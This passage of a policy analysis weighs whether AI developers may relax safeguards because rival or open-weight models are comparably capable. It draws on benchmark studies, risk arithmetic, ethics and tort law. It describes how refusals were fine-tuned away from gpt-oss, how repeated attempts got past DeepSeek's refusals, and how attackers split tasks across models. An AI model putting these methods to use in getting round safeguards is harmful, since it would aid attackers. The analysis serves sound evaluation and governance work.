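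The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. A developer can choose to report only the tests its model does well on, and public questions can end up in training data. CAISI avoided the first problem by committing to its list of tests in advance, and reduced the second by including unpublished tests.

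Another Chinese company, Z.ai, said its open-weight model GLM-5.2 was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test. Z.ai reported no results for cyber capabilities or safeguards, the two subjects that matter most to a developer citing GLM-5.2 as a reason to relax its own safeguards against hacking.

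The pattern extends beyond these two companies. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind the best closed ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private tests. A developer that relied on public scores could conclude that a rival had caught up several months before it did. The rival wants its model to look strong, and a developer that hopes to save money on safeguards has little reason to question the rival's scores.

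Limited access can also cause the opposite error, underestimating the other model. If outsiders can reach a closed model only through a filtered product, the filters may hide what the model can do. Measuring its full capability then requires its developer's cooperation, which a competitor may not get.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

OpenAI published a detailed comparison with other companies' models in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI's researchers, examines what an attacker could do with the larger model after modifying it. Developers of earlier open-weight models had often reported only how frequently a model refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about a model whose users can train the refusals away.

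The researchers therefore acted as the attacker. They trained one version to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking, with access to tools such as a web browser. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

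They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High capability, and with three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse, so refusals would not hide its capability.

| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Modified gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
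| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting protocols not found online | Worse | Better than its open-weight competitors |
| Tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Similar on average | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

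The modified model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. Extra training helped very little with hacking, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. Neither model could break into the simulated computer networks without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI used these results in its release decision. OpenAI first asked whether attackers could raise the model to High capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that they could not, even with OpenAI's own training methods. OpenAI then asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level on most tests.

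The comparison with rivals therefore supported a release that had already passed an absolute test. OpenAI did not use its marginal-risk clause, which concerns the safeguards required for High and Critical models. The study doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if the modified model had reached High capability and an equally dangerous open model had already existed.

Wallace and colleagues emphasized the comparison with other models more than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company would have few ways to intervene after releasing the weights. That is at least as good a reason to check the absolute risk. They agree and recommend considering absolute risk as well, because the baseline could drift until open models reach High or Critical levels.

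The comparison was also uneven. The researchers trained gpt-oss to be dangerous but not the three Chinese models, because they could not afford to modify every model. They probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models, and so overstated how much gpt-oss added. That is the safer error for a company deciding whether to release a model. The fairer comparison, which used the unmodified gpt-oss without a browser, found an open model at or near its level on most tests.

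It is harder to tell which way other limitations bias the results. Most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and some results were uncertain by several percentage points. Wallace and colleagues also compared the models only by their test scores, but an attacker might prefer a model with a slightly lower score if it was easier to modify or made up fewer facts.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

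The models in that study are now more than a year old. Several organizations have since estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, usually by finding when a closed model first reached the same level. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, keeps a list of its estimates in *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using both short tasks and long attacks on simulated networks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete.

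Two newer estimates cover the autumn and winter of 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a hacking index that Epoch AI compiled. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | What it measures | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Leading models, on average | General capability | 3 months |
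| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General capability | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models, on average | General capability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General capability | 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months on short tasks, 7 on long attacks |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Leading models | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
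| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General capability | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General capability | 177 days |

In late 2026, the best open-weight models seem to be roughly three to seven months behind, depending on the skill and the test. The figures do not show a clear trend, because the organizations used different tests and some measured one model while others averaged several. On UK AISI's own hacking tests, however, the gap narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026.

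Averages also hide sudden changes. UK AISI cautioned that its figures could not predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) partly answered this by testing Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, just before the planned release of its weights. On a simulated attack of 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the strongest US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, whereas the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven.

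On a separate test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's report earlier that month had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark, so a difference of a few points between two models should not be used to decide whether one has caught up with the other.

These lags mean that a developer releasing the world's most capable model cannot truthfully say that an open-weight model already matches it, though it might be able to say so half a year later. Companies whose models trail the frontier can make the claim much sooner.

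However, a clause that refers only to a threshold can hide a gap between the two models. In the earlier table of baselines, the best open-weight model scored 62 and the developer's new model scored 80. Both exceed the threshold of 60 based on the tools of 2021, so the developer could report that a comparable model is freely available even though its own model is 18 points more helpful to an attacker. The reviewer needs to see both scores as well as whether each model crossed the threshold.

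A model that lags behind the frontier can still do real damage. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for six releases at about $1,000 each. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai had delayed releasing the model's weights while it completed safety work. Barry later measured GLM-5.3 as six to seven months behind the frontier, so Z.ai's claim that it rivalled the top US models was probably too generous.

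There is less evidence on biology. UK AISI tested only hacking and warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. A developer that wants to relax its biological safeguards because of an open-weight model cannot rely on either report to show that the model is equally dangerous in biology. It would have to run or commission its own tests of the model's biological capabilities.

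### Whether the other model is less protected

An open-weight model is almost certainly less protected, because its developer can no longer enforce safeguards after releasing it. UK AISI reports that safeguards hardly interfered with its testing. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusals.

Tests that only ask an open-weight model dangerous questions can make it look much safer than it is. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks but were less openly malicious, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the US models did. CAISI treats such results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who hosts it can remove the refusals altogether.

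The reviewer still has to check that the weights are available. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a product on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. For those eleven days it was a closed model, and Moonshot could have changed its plans.

A developer might also try to build protection into the weights by removing dangerous material from the training data, since users could not restore the missing knowledge just by switching off refusals. The evidence from gpt-oss is discouraging, because it did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model, even though OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biological training data for gpt-oss and not for o4-mini.

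The second claim, that the other model is less protected, is much harder to establish when that model is closed. Williams and colleagues point out that companies may keep some safeguards confidential for competitive or security reasons, and that a model's answers do not reveal all the safeguards around it. For example, a company might review suspicious accounts by hand, which a short test would never trigger. Two companies may also use different methods that work equally well. An outsider that counts only the safeguards it recognizes will underestimate the rival's protection.

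In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. One test used 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised versions, such as a translation or a request phrased as history. The Claude models scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. But when OpenAI's staff read the answers, they concluded that most of this difference came from mistakes by the automated grader, which tended to mark careful, partial refusals as failures. It made these mistakes with every model, but more often with the Claude models.

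If OpenAI had used the raw scores to justify weaker safeguards, its argument would have relied partly on a marking error. Even after the manual review, the same test showed that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two of OpenAI's own models, were much easier to trick than o3, o4-mini or the Claude models.

Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models gave a somewhat different ranking. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse. o4-mini therefore did worse in Anthropic's tests of whether it would cooperate with misuse than in OpenAI's tests of whether disguised requests could trick it. Both results may be correct, but a company could cite whichever one suited its argument.

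The exercise could not show how well either company protected its products. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models to run the tests, which is normal when examining a model's own behaviour. But Opus 4's safeguards against helping with weapons included separate programs that check questions and answers. A test with those programs switched off would miss a central part of the defence. OpenAI did not aim for exact comparisons and warned against sweeping conclusions from the results.

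CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 used a better design for this purpose. It measured the closed US models' capabilities with their outer safeguards switched off, then tested their safeguards with the settings ordinary customers get. It therefore measured what the models could do separately from how easily people could make them do it.

The safeguard tests were still narrow. The hacking set contained only 30 requests, and CAISI tried only publicly known tricks for getting past refusals, so a determined attacker might have done better. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 was less informative about relative protection. It showed that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but the institutes tested the US models with their outer safeguards off, so they did not measure how much better the US products would have done.

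In the running example, the developer's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 20%. If an outsider sends the rival 30 requests and it blocks six, the rival's true block rate is probably between 10% and 37%, assuming the requests are a random sample of what attackers ask. That is enough to establish that the rival is far less protected. But OpenAI's clause would require the developer to remain more protective than the rival, and 30 requests are too few to show that it would if it lowered its own rate to 30%.

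Tests by different institutes are also hard to compare. Raconteur, a business publication, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the lack of standardization between the British and American institutes. If one institute tests the developer's model and the other tests the rival's, part of any difference in results may come from their methods.

### What a reviewer should ask for

A safety committee, auditor or regulator reviewing a request to relax safeguards should ask for evidence that would persuade someone with no stake in the answer:

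1. **Results for both models from the same tests**, in the specific area of danger, with the same tools, time and spending limits. Some of the tests should be unpublished, and whoever runs them should fix the list before seeing any results.
2. **Actual scores and their margins of error.** A statement that both models crossed a threshold is not enough.
3. **Separate tests of capability and protection.** The first should switch safeguards off where possible, while the second should use each model as the public gets it.
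4. **A sample of the graded answers**, read by people who know the subject.
5. **Proof of availability** on the day of the decision, including the exact version of the rival's model and whether anyone can download its weights.
6. **The rival's reply**, if its model is closed. The rival could correct mistakes about safeguards that outsiders cannot see, although it has its own reasons to make them sound strong.

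Methods for the third item already exist. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles that form a step-by-step plan, and UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of how to turn such evaluations into an argument that a model is safe enough to deploy. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies commonly use such methods even on their own safeguards. A company needs to know how well its own safeguards work before it can say that a rival's are worse.

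The reviewer should also ask which way each weakness in the evidence pushes the decision.

| Mistake | What the developer wrongly believes | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts the rival's published scores | The rival is more capable than it is | Relaxes too soon |
| It tests its own model less thoroughly than the rival's | The two models are equally capable | Relaxes too soon |
| It tests the rival's model less thoroughly than its own | The rival is less capable than it is | Keeps safeguards too long |
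| It tests a closed rival with the outer filters off | The rival is less protected than it is | Relaxes too soon |
| Its grader marks careful answers as harmful, mostly for the rival | The rival is less protected than it is | Relaxes too soon |
| It tests an open-weight model only by asking it questions | The rival is more protected than it is | Keeps safeguards too long |

A developer that keeps safeguards too long burdens legitimate users needlessly, but it can correct that mistake as soon as better tests arrive. If it relaxes them too soon, it cannot take back dangerous help that the model has already given. The developer asking for the change should therefore have to prove that the other model is both as capable and less protected, and the safeguards should stay in place while either claim is in serious doubt.

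Doubts about whether the other model is as capable and whether it is less protected add up. If a reviewer is 80% confident of each claim, and the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is only 64%. To be 90% confident of both, the reviewer would need to be about 95% confident of each. This is easier when the other model is open-weight, because its release removes most of the doubt about safeguards and anyone can repeat the capability tests. When the other model is closed, a reviewer often can't be that confident without help from its developer.

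## Estimating whether total risk would rise

Even if the evidence confirms that the rival's model is as capable and less protected, the developer still has to show that weakening its own safeguards would add little harm. That claim depends on substitution, in which someone who wants dangerous help is refused and gets it elsewhere. A criminal might do this, but a person who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice would not, and substitution does not apply to a model that escapes its developer's control.

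### Misuse

Williams and colleagues give three conditions that must hold if misuse is to stay at the same level after a developer lowers its safeguards to match an equally capable rival's:

1. Attackers know about the rival's model. They may not, if nobody has publicized what it can do, and may go to a more famous model instead.
2. They can switch to it with little effort. This is probably true in most cases, but moving from a closed model to an open-weight one can be hard.
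3. They gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely.

To see how much depends on switching, suppose a developer's filters turn away 100 would-be attackers a year. Seventy of them move to the rival's model, and the other 30 give up because they haven't heard of it or can't get it to work. One percent of the attackers who have a capable model succeed.

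successes with safeguards = 100 × 70% × 1% = 0.7 a year

successes without safeguards = 100 × 1% = 1.0 a year

Dropping the safeguards adds 0.3 successful attacks a year, a rise of 43%. If each attack kills 10,000 people, that is 3,000 more expected deaths a year. The result depends heavily on the share who switch.

| Blocked attackers who switch | Successes with safeguards | Successes without | Increase |
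|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |
| 95% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 11% |
| 70% | 0.70 | 1.00 | 43% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 400% |

A developer can therefore claim "no increase" only if every blocked attacker switches to the rival's model. The developer could make the percentage increase look smaller by counting more attackers. If another 900 attackers use the rival's model from the start, they add nine successes a year whatever the developer does, and the total rises from 9.7 to 10.0, or about 3%. There are still 0.3 extra successful attacks a year, so a reviewer should ask for that number as well as the percentage.

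Staying slightly more protective than the rival, as OpenAI's clause requires, doesn't help much. Suppose the developer weakens its filters until they stop only 30 of the 100 attackers. Seventy now get help directly, and 21 of the 30 who are still blocked switch to the rival. In total, 91 attackers have access, and expected successes rise by 30% to 0.91.

The example probably overstates how much the clause would raise risk, because it gives every attacker the same chance of success. The 30 who give up are probably less determined and less skilled than the 70 who switch. If only one in a thousand of those 30 would have succeeded, dropping the safeguards adds 0.03 attacks, a rise of about 4%. Such a low success rate seems plausible for attacks that still take months of skilled work. It is less plausible if the model does most of the work, since less determined attackers could then succeed too.

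#### Do blocked attackers switch?

The security company ReliaQuest announced its yearly study of AI in cybercrime in *AI is making existing cyberattacks faster, cheaper and harder to detect* (2026). According to the news site IT Brief UK, the study found that users of criminal forums repeatedly complained about the safeguards in Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, and increasingly preferred open-weight models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. One poster called GPT models "unusable for a long time now."

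But many criminals stay with the hosted products they know, seemingly because these are easy to reach and need no equipment. The security company Transmit Security cites a 2026 CrowdStrike report, which found that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model. Google's threat researchers found that some underground products sold as private, custom-built malicious models were really commercial AI services with a new front end. Forum mentions are a poor measure of use, since some of them are complaints about refusals. Still, those complaints suggest that safeguards do get in criminals' way, and the fact that criminals keep coming back suggests that switching takes some effort.

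How hard it is to switch also depends on the attacker. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so they pose a risk mainly in the hands of well-resourced attackers. According to a Lawfare article from earlier in 2026, open-weight models were speeding up the work of expert hackers, but an attacker could not simply ask one to run a whole campaign. Kimi K3 has since completed an entire simulated attack in one of ten attempts, so the gap between experts and novices may be closing.

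None of this evidence gives a switching rate, and almost all of it concerns people who hack or defraud for money. Someone planning a biological attack might try much harder than a fraudster to find a model that helps, or might know much less about where to look. A developer that assumes a rate of 95% should explain where the figure comes from and show how its conclusion would change if the rate were 70%.

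*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends modeling the whole route to harm, which can show the step where most attackers fail and how several capabilities interact. For example, if an attacker refused by one chatbot mainly lacks laboratory skill, access to a second chatbot may matter little. The resulting risk estimate can be checked against yearly harm figures. If it forecast ten times more damage and the figures show no change, it should be reviewed. This check works for fraud, which happens every day, but yearly figures provide very little evidence about an attack that might happen once in a century.

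A company with a hosted product can ban attackers and report them, but nobody can watch how people use an open-weight model on their own computers. Safeguards that drive every criminal to open-weight models therefore remove the chance to detect them. A developer that relaxed its filters but kept monitoring accounts might do less damage than calculated, although it would usually catch people only after helping them. That delay may be tolerable for a fraud that takes months, but not for instructions that an attacker needs to read only once.

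#### Attackers who use more than one model

The calculation so far treats the two models as substitutes. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that they can also be complements. Their attacker divided a malicious task into parts, and gave the difficult but innocent parts to a strong model that refuses malicious requests and the easy but malicious parts to a weak model that doesn't. On one set of programming tasks, a combination of Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model managed more than about 3% alone. (The match with the 43% in the example above is a coincidence.)

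These models are now long out of date, and the experiment relied on one language model to write the tasks and another to grade the results, because paying experts to mark about 12,000 answers would have cost too much. The gains also varied a great deal. One of the weaker models succeeded about a quarter of the time alone and no more often when paired with the smallest Claude model. But Jones and colleagues found that success rates rose as either model improved, and concluded that even a perfectly behaved model could add a lot of marginal risk.

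*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) later extended this idea, finding that an open model can become better at harmful tasks when trained on a protected model's harmless answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company was increasingly finding attackers who seemed to use several models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes a Russian-based actor who used ChatGPT to write prompts for what looked like another company's video model, and a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to refine phishing tools they wanted to run on DeepSeek. The hacker in the Lawfare article used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 together against at least 14 companies.

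Relaxing safeguards can raise total risk even if every blocked attacker already switches to a comparable model, provided that using both models helps. Suppose the safeguards block 100 attackers a year, all of them switch, and access to a second unprotected model would raise each one's chance of success from 1% to 1.5%. Relaxing the safeguards would then raise expected successes from 1.0 to 1.5 a year.

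The likelihood of such a gain depends on why the two models differ. Jones and colleagues paired a strong model with a much weaker one, whereas a marginal-risk clause applies when the rival's model is supposed to be just as strong. An attacker who already has an equally capable model without safeguards has less reason to add another, unless each is good at something the other isn't. The experiment more closely matches the case where a developer has overrated its rival's model. It also gives a reason to doubt the safeguards, since the strong model's refusals did nothing to stop requests that looked innocent. If a developer's filters are easy to get around in this way, relaxing them removes less protection than their block rate implies.

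### Accidents

Some safeguards, unlike misuse filters, protect users from harm they didn't seek. A rival's lack of these safeguards doesn't make relaxing them any safer, because the harms grow with the number of people exposed to a risky model. Williams and colleagues give three examples of such harm: bad health advice, assistance with suicide attempts, and the worsening mental state that some people develop in long conversations with a chatbot ("AI psychosis").

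Suppose a rival has 10 million users, and its weak safeguards let one in 100,000 of them, or 100 people, come to serious harm each year. The developer has 200 million users and better safeguards, so only one in a million, or 200 people, come to serious harm each year. If the developer weakens its safeguards to match the rival's, 2,000 of its users come to harm each year, and the total rises from 300 to 2,100. Someone who gets sound medical advice from the developer's model has no reason to look for worse advice elsewhere. People who ask for help with self-harm are a partial exception, because some of them might try another chatbot after a refusal.

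Whether total risk would rise depends partly on how many people use each model, which test scores don't measure. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a score that accounts for this, adapted from banking rules that require more capital against riskier assets. The score multiplies the computing power used to train a model by two factors between 0 and 1. One is for autonomy and the other is for reach, meaning the share of users and connected systems the model could affect if it misbehaved. A supervisor would recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changed. A capable model would never score zero, even if its developer kept it in isolation.

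The measure also has a moving baseline, because it scores a model's reach relative to that of the most widely used model. A model that can affect 50 million people scores 0.1 when the leader can affect 500 million. If the leader's reach doubles, the smaller model's score falls to 0.05, even though the same 50 million people are still exposed. The proposal presents this as an advantage for supervising a whole industry. The actual number of users is a better measure for deciding how well one company should protect them.

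### Loss of control

If each of *n* developers has an independent probability *p* of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is:

total risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If two developers each pose a 1% risk, the total risk is 1.99%, almost double the risk from one. A safeguard that keeps a model contained therefore reduces total risk nearly as much as it would if there were no rival, even when the rival has no such safeguard. Suppose the rival's risk is 5% and the developer's is 1%, for a total of 5.95%. If the developer drops its containment measures to match the rival and its own risk rises by four percentage points to 5%, the total rises by 3.8 points to 9.75%.

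The result changes when the individual risks are very high.

| Risk from each developer | Total with one | Total with two | Total with three | Added by the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.99% | 2.97% | 0.98 points |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 27.1% | 8.1 points |
| 80% | 80% | 96% | 99.2% | 3.2 points |

If three developers each have an 80% chance of causing a disaster, removing one lowers the total risk only from 99.2% to 96%. Measured by marginal risk, each of them looks less dangerous than a developer with a 10% chance and two equally careful competitors. This is only because each reckless developer's competitors are just as reckless, so a test based on marginal risk alone is most lenient when total risk is highest.

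The formula assumes that the developers' failures are independent, but they probably aren't, since the companies use similar technology. At the extreme, if both models escape only when a technique they share fails, and each has a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is still 1%. The formula can also understate the danger. Williams and colleagues warn that several escaped models might amplify one another's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies, which would make two escapes more than twice as bad as one.

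#### The argument over "marginal risk"

The 80% figures come from a dispute on the forum LessWrong. David Scott Krueger, who writes the newsletter The Real AI, had posted the criticism of marginal-risk reasoning that uses the example of careless virus laboratories. Krueger argued, among other things, that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's marginal risk should be no more than three to ten times smaller than the total. If the total is a serious chance of human extinction, Krueger argued, a tenth of it is still unacceptable.

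A commenter disputed this calculation. Suppose each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone and a 10% chance of having made it safe by then, and the first to build one decides the outcome. The chance of extinction is then about 72% with one developer, 86% with two and 89% with three, so the third adds about three points, far less than a third of the total.

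Krueger agreed that the original estimate was too naive and amended the post. The commenter was not defending the companies, though, and both objected that the calculation takes other developers' behaviour as given and so ignores the possibility that all developers might agree to stop. Krueger added that extra developers intensify competition, which could push everyone to take more risks, and that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering other people's lives.

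One participant said that Krueger had missed the actual argument for having a company like Anthropic, though without defending it. According to the participant, people who work there believe their presence improves the odds of a good outcome, and don't excuse themselves by saying that they add only a little danger. Krueger answered that the criticism was aimed at the growing official use of marginal risk as a concept, not at anyone's reasons for taking a job.

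If costly safeguards drove a careful company out of business and reckless ones took its customers, total risk might rise. This argument deserves to be taken seriously, because an estimate of total risk has to count the harm a developer prevents as well as the harm it adds. But it fits poorly with a marginal-risk clause, because a company that claims to make the world safer by being more careful than its rivals weakens that claim as it lowers its safeguards toward theirs.

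### Whether a small difference excuses the developer

People disagree about whether a small marginal effect makes the decision right. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, goes through the philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 discussion of this question. A chemist is offered a job developing chemical weapons. If the chemist refuses, somebody else will take the job and the weapons will still be made. Glover was a consequentialist, which means he judged acts by their results alone, and he accepted that taking the job isn't wrong if it would truly change nothing.

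Glover also thought that people say "it makes no difference" far too easily. One mistake is a size illusion, in which a harm looks small because it is a small share of a large problem. In an earlier example, a new model added 20 expected deaths to the existing 1,000. Those 20 deaths matter as much as they would if the other 1,000 didn't exist.

Another mistake is to count an effect as zero because nobody can notice it. Glover imagined 100 villagers, each with a plate of 100 beans, and 100 bandits who each take one bean from every plate. No villager would notice one missing bean, but the whole village goes hungry. Glover held that each bandit is responsible for taking 100 beans, which is one villager's lunch. Baseline drift has the same structure, because many releases each add too little for any test to detect.

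Some harms have a sharp threshold beyond which extra acts change nothing, as extra votes change nothing once a candidate has won. Much of the disagreement about marginal-risk clauses is about whether AI misuse is this kind of harm. If every attacker already has the rival's model and can use it, the threshold has been passed and the developer's filters prevent no further harm. If 30 in 100 attackers would give up when blocked, the filters still prevent some harm.

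Glover also worried that if people came to believe that harmful acts are fine whenever they make no difference, they would talk themselves into terrible behaviour with bad arguments. He considered whether such a principle might have to be kept from the public for that reason. The worry applies well to companies, because a safety framework is a public document and a company deciding whether its own safeguards still matter would save money by dropping them. The worry therefore supports giving the decision to somebody else.

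#### Parfit's change of mind

Derek Parfit, another British philosopher, at first tried to explain the wrongness differently. In the best-known case, retold in the New Statesman, a thousand torturers each press a button that very slightly increases the current for each of a thousand victims. The victims end up in agony, but no torturer has made any one victim's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the harm would have happened without it. On that view, a developer that joins a group of reckless companies acts wrongly however small its own contribution.

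Four years later, in the unfinished draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew the argument. He discusses two men who shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Neither man made the victim die sooner. Judged by the actual results, the two acted wrongly together, but neither did individually. Parfit thought that blame depends instead on what each man had reason to believe when he fired. If neither knew about the other, each had every reason to think he was killing someone, and each is as guilty as a successful murderer. If they had agreed to shoot together, each is guilty because his agreement made the other more likely to shoot.

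The hard case is when each man is certain that the other will fire. A developer that relies on a marginal-risk clause in effect claims the same certainty about its rival, which it can rarely have. The rival may improve its filters, withdraw its model or have better safeguards than outsiders can see. Under such uncertainty, Parfit advises choosing the better option if there is even a slight chance that enough others will, provided that doing so can't make things worse.

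That proviso matters because safeguards have downsides. Parfit noted that if a lone cooperator's restraint does some harm and achieves nothing, it makes the outcome slightly worse, so the answer depends on how likely the others are to join in. Suppose that the benefit of both developers protecting their models is 100 times the harm done by one developer's safeguards, and that one protected model achieves nothing without the other. The developer should then keep its safeguards if there is more than a 1% chance that its rival will adopt its own. Assuming that one protected model achieves nothing alone is about as favourable to relaxing safeguards as possible, since in practice one company's filters usually stop somebody.

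*Overdetermination and Obligation* rejects the earlier view that an act is wrong because of what the whole group brings about, and argues that whether it is wrong depends on the intentions of the people acting. By that standard, if two developers made the same change with the same effect on total risk, it might be permissible for one that wanted to stop refusing vaccine researchers but not for one that wanted its rival's customers. A regulator could hardly base a rule on this, because companies usually have both motives.

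### Harm with more than one sufficient cause in tort law

Courts have faced similar questions when deciding who should compensate the victims of an injury. Under the usual "but-for" test, a defendant is liable only if the victim would probably have escaped the harm had the defendant not acted wrongfully. This test favors a developer with a marginal-risk clause. In the example with 100 attackers, 70% of successful attacks would have happened anyway, so a victim could not use the averages alone to show that weaker safeguards were probably to blame.

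The test fails when several wrongdoers each do enough to cause the harm. Kohn (2022), in *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes*, describes the standard American case, from 1920. Sparks from a railway engine started a fire, which merged with another of unknown origin and burned the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have burned it, but the court still held the railway liable. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, likewise counts each of several acts as a cause if each alone would have caused the harm at the same time.

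American lawyers disagree about what should happen if the other cause was innocent. When Kohn wrote, the body that writes the Restatement was debating whether to bar compensation in that situation. The law is clearer when both causes were wrongful. According to the legal scholar Anthony Sebok (2024), the Restatement firmly supports liability in that case, and he reports in *Damages* that a later volume makes both parties liable for all or part of the damages. So the more convincingly a developer shows that a rival was reckless, the closer it comes to the situation in which the law most clearly holds both responsible.

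The exception is narrow. Garmisa (2021) reports that the highest court in Massachusetts kept the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes. The Restatement's rule covers only causes that operate at the same time, so it would not apply if an attacker used the developer's model and never used the rival's. A court might then find that the developer's model helped to cause the harm, or it might accept that the attacker would have switched to the rival's. A victim would also have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, even though a criminal chose to carry out the attack.

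English law goes further for mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by asbestos. Doctors usually can't tell whose asbestos was responsible. As the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011) explains, anyone who wrongfully exposed the victim to a significant quantity is liable for the whole loss, because they materially increased the risk. The employer in that case had raised Enid Costello's total exposure by 18%. It argued that it should be liable only if it had more than doubled the exposure she would have had anyway. The court disagreed and held it liable.

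Under the asbestos rule, a developer that raised the risk of attack by 43% could not escape liability by pointing out that most attacks would have happened anyway. But English judges created the rule because scientists could not identify the cause, and they have not made it the general test for injuries. An AI company's records might show which model an attacker used, which would reduce the need for an exception.

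A marginal-risk clause could also weaken the developer's legal defence. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that recognizes a danger, protects against it and later relaxes the protection will struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. OpenAI's clause requires the company to publicly acknowledge each such change, and a victim's lawyer could use that acknowledgement as evidence.

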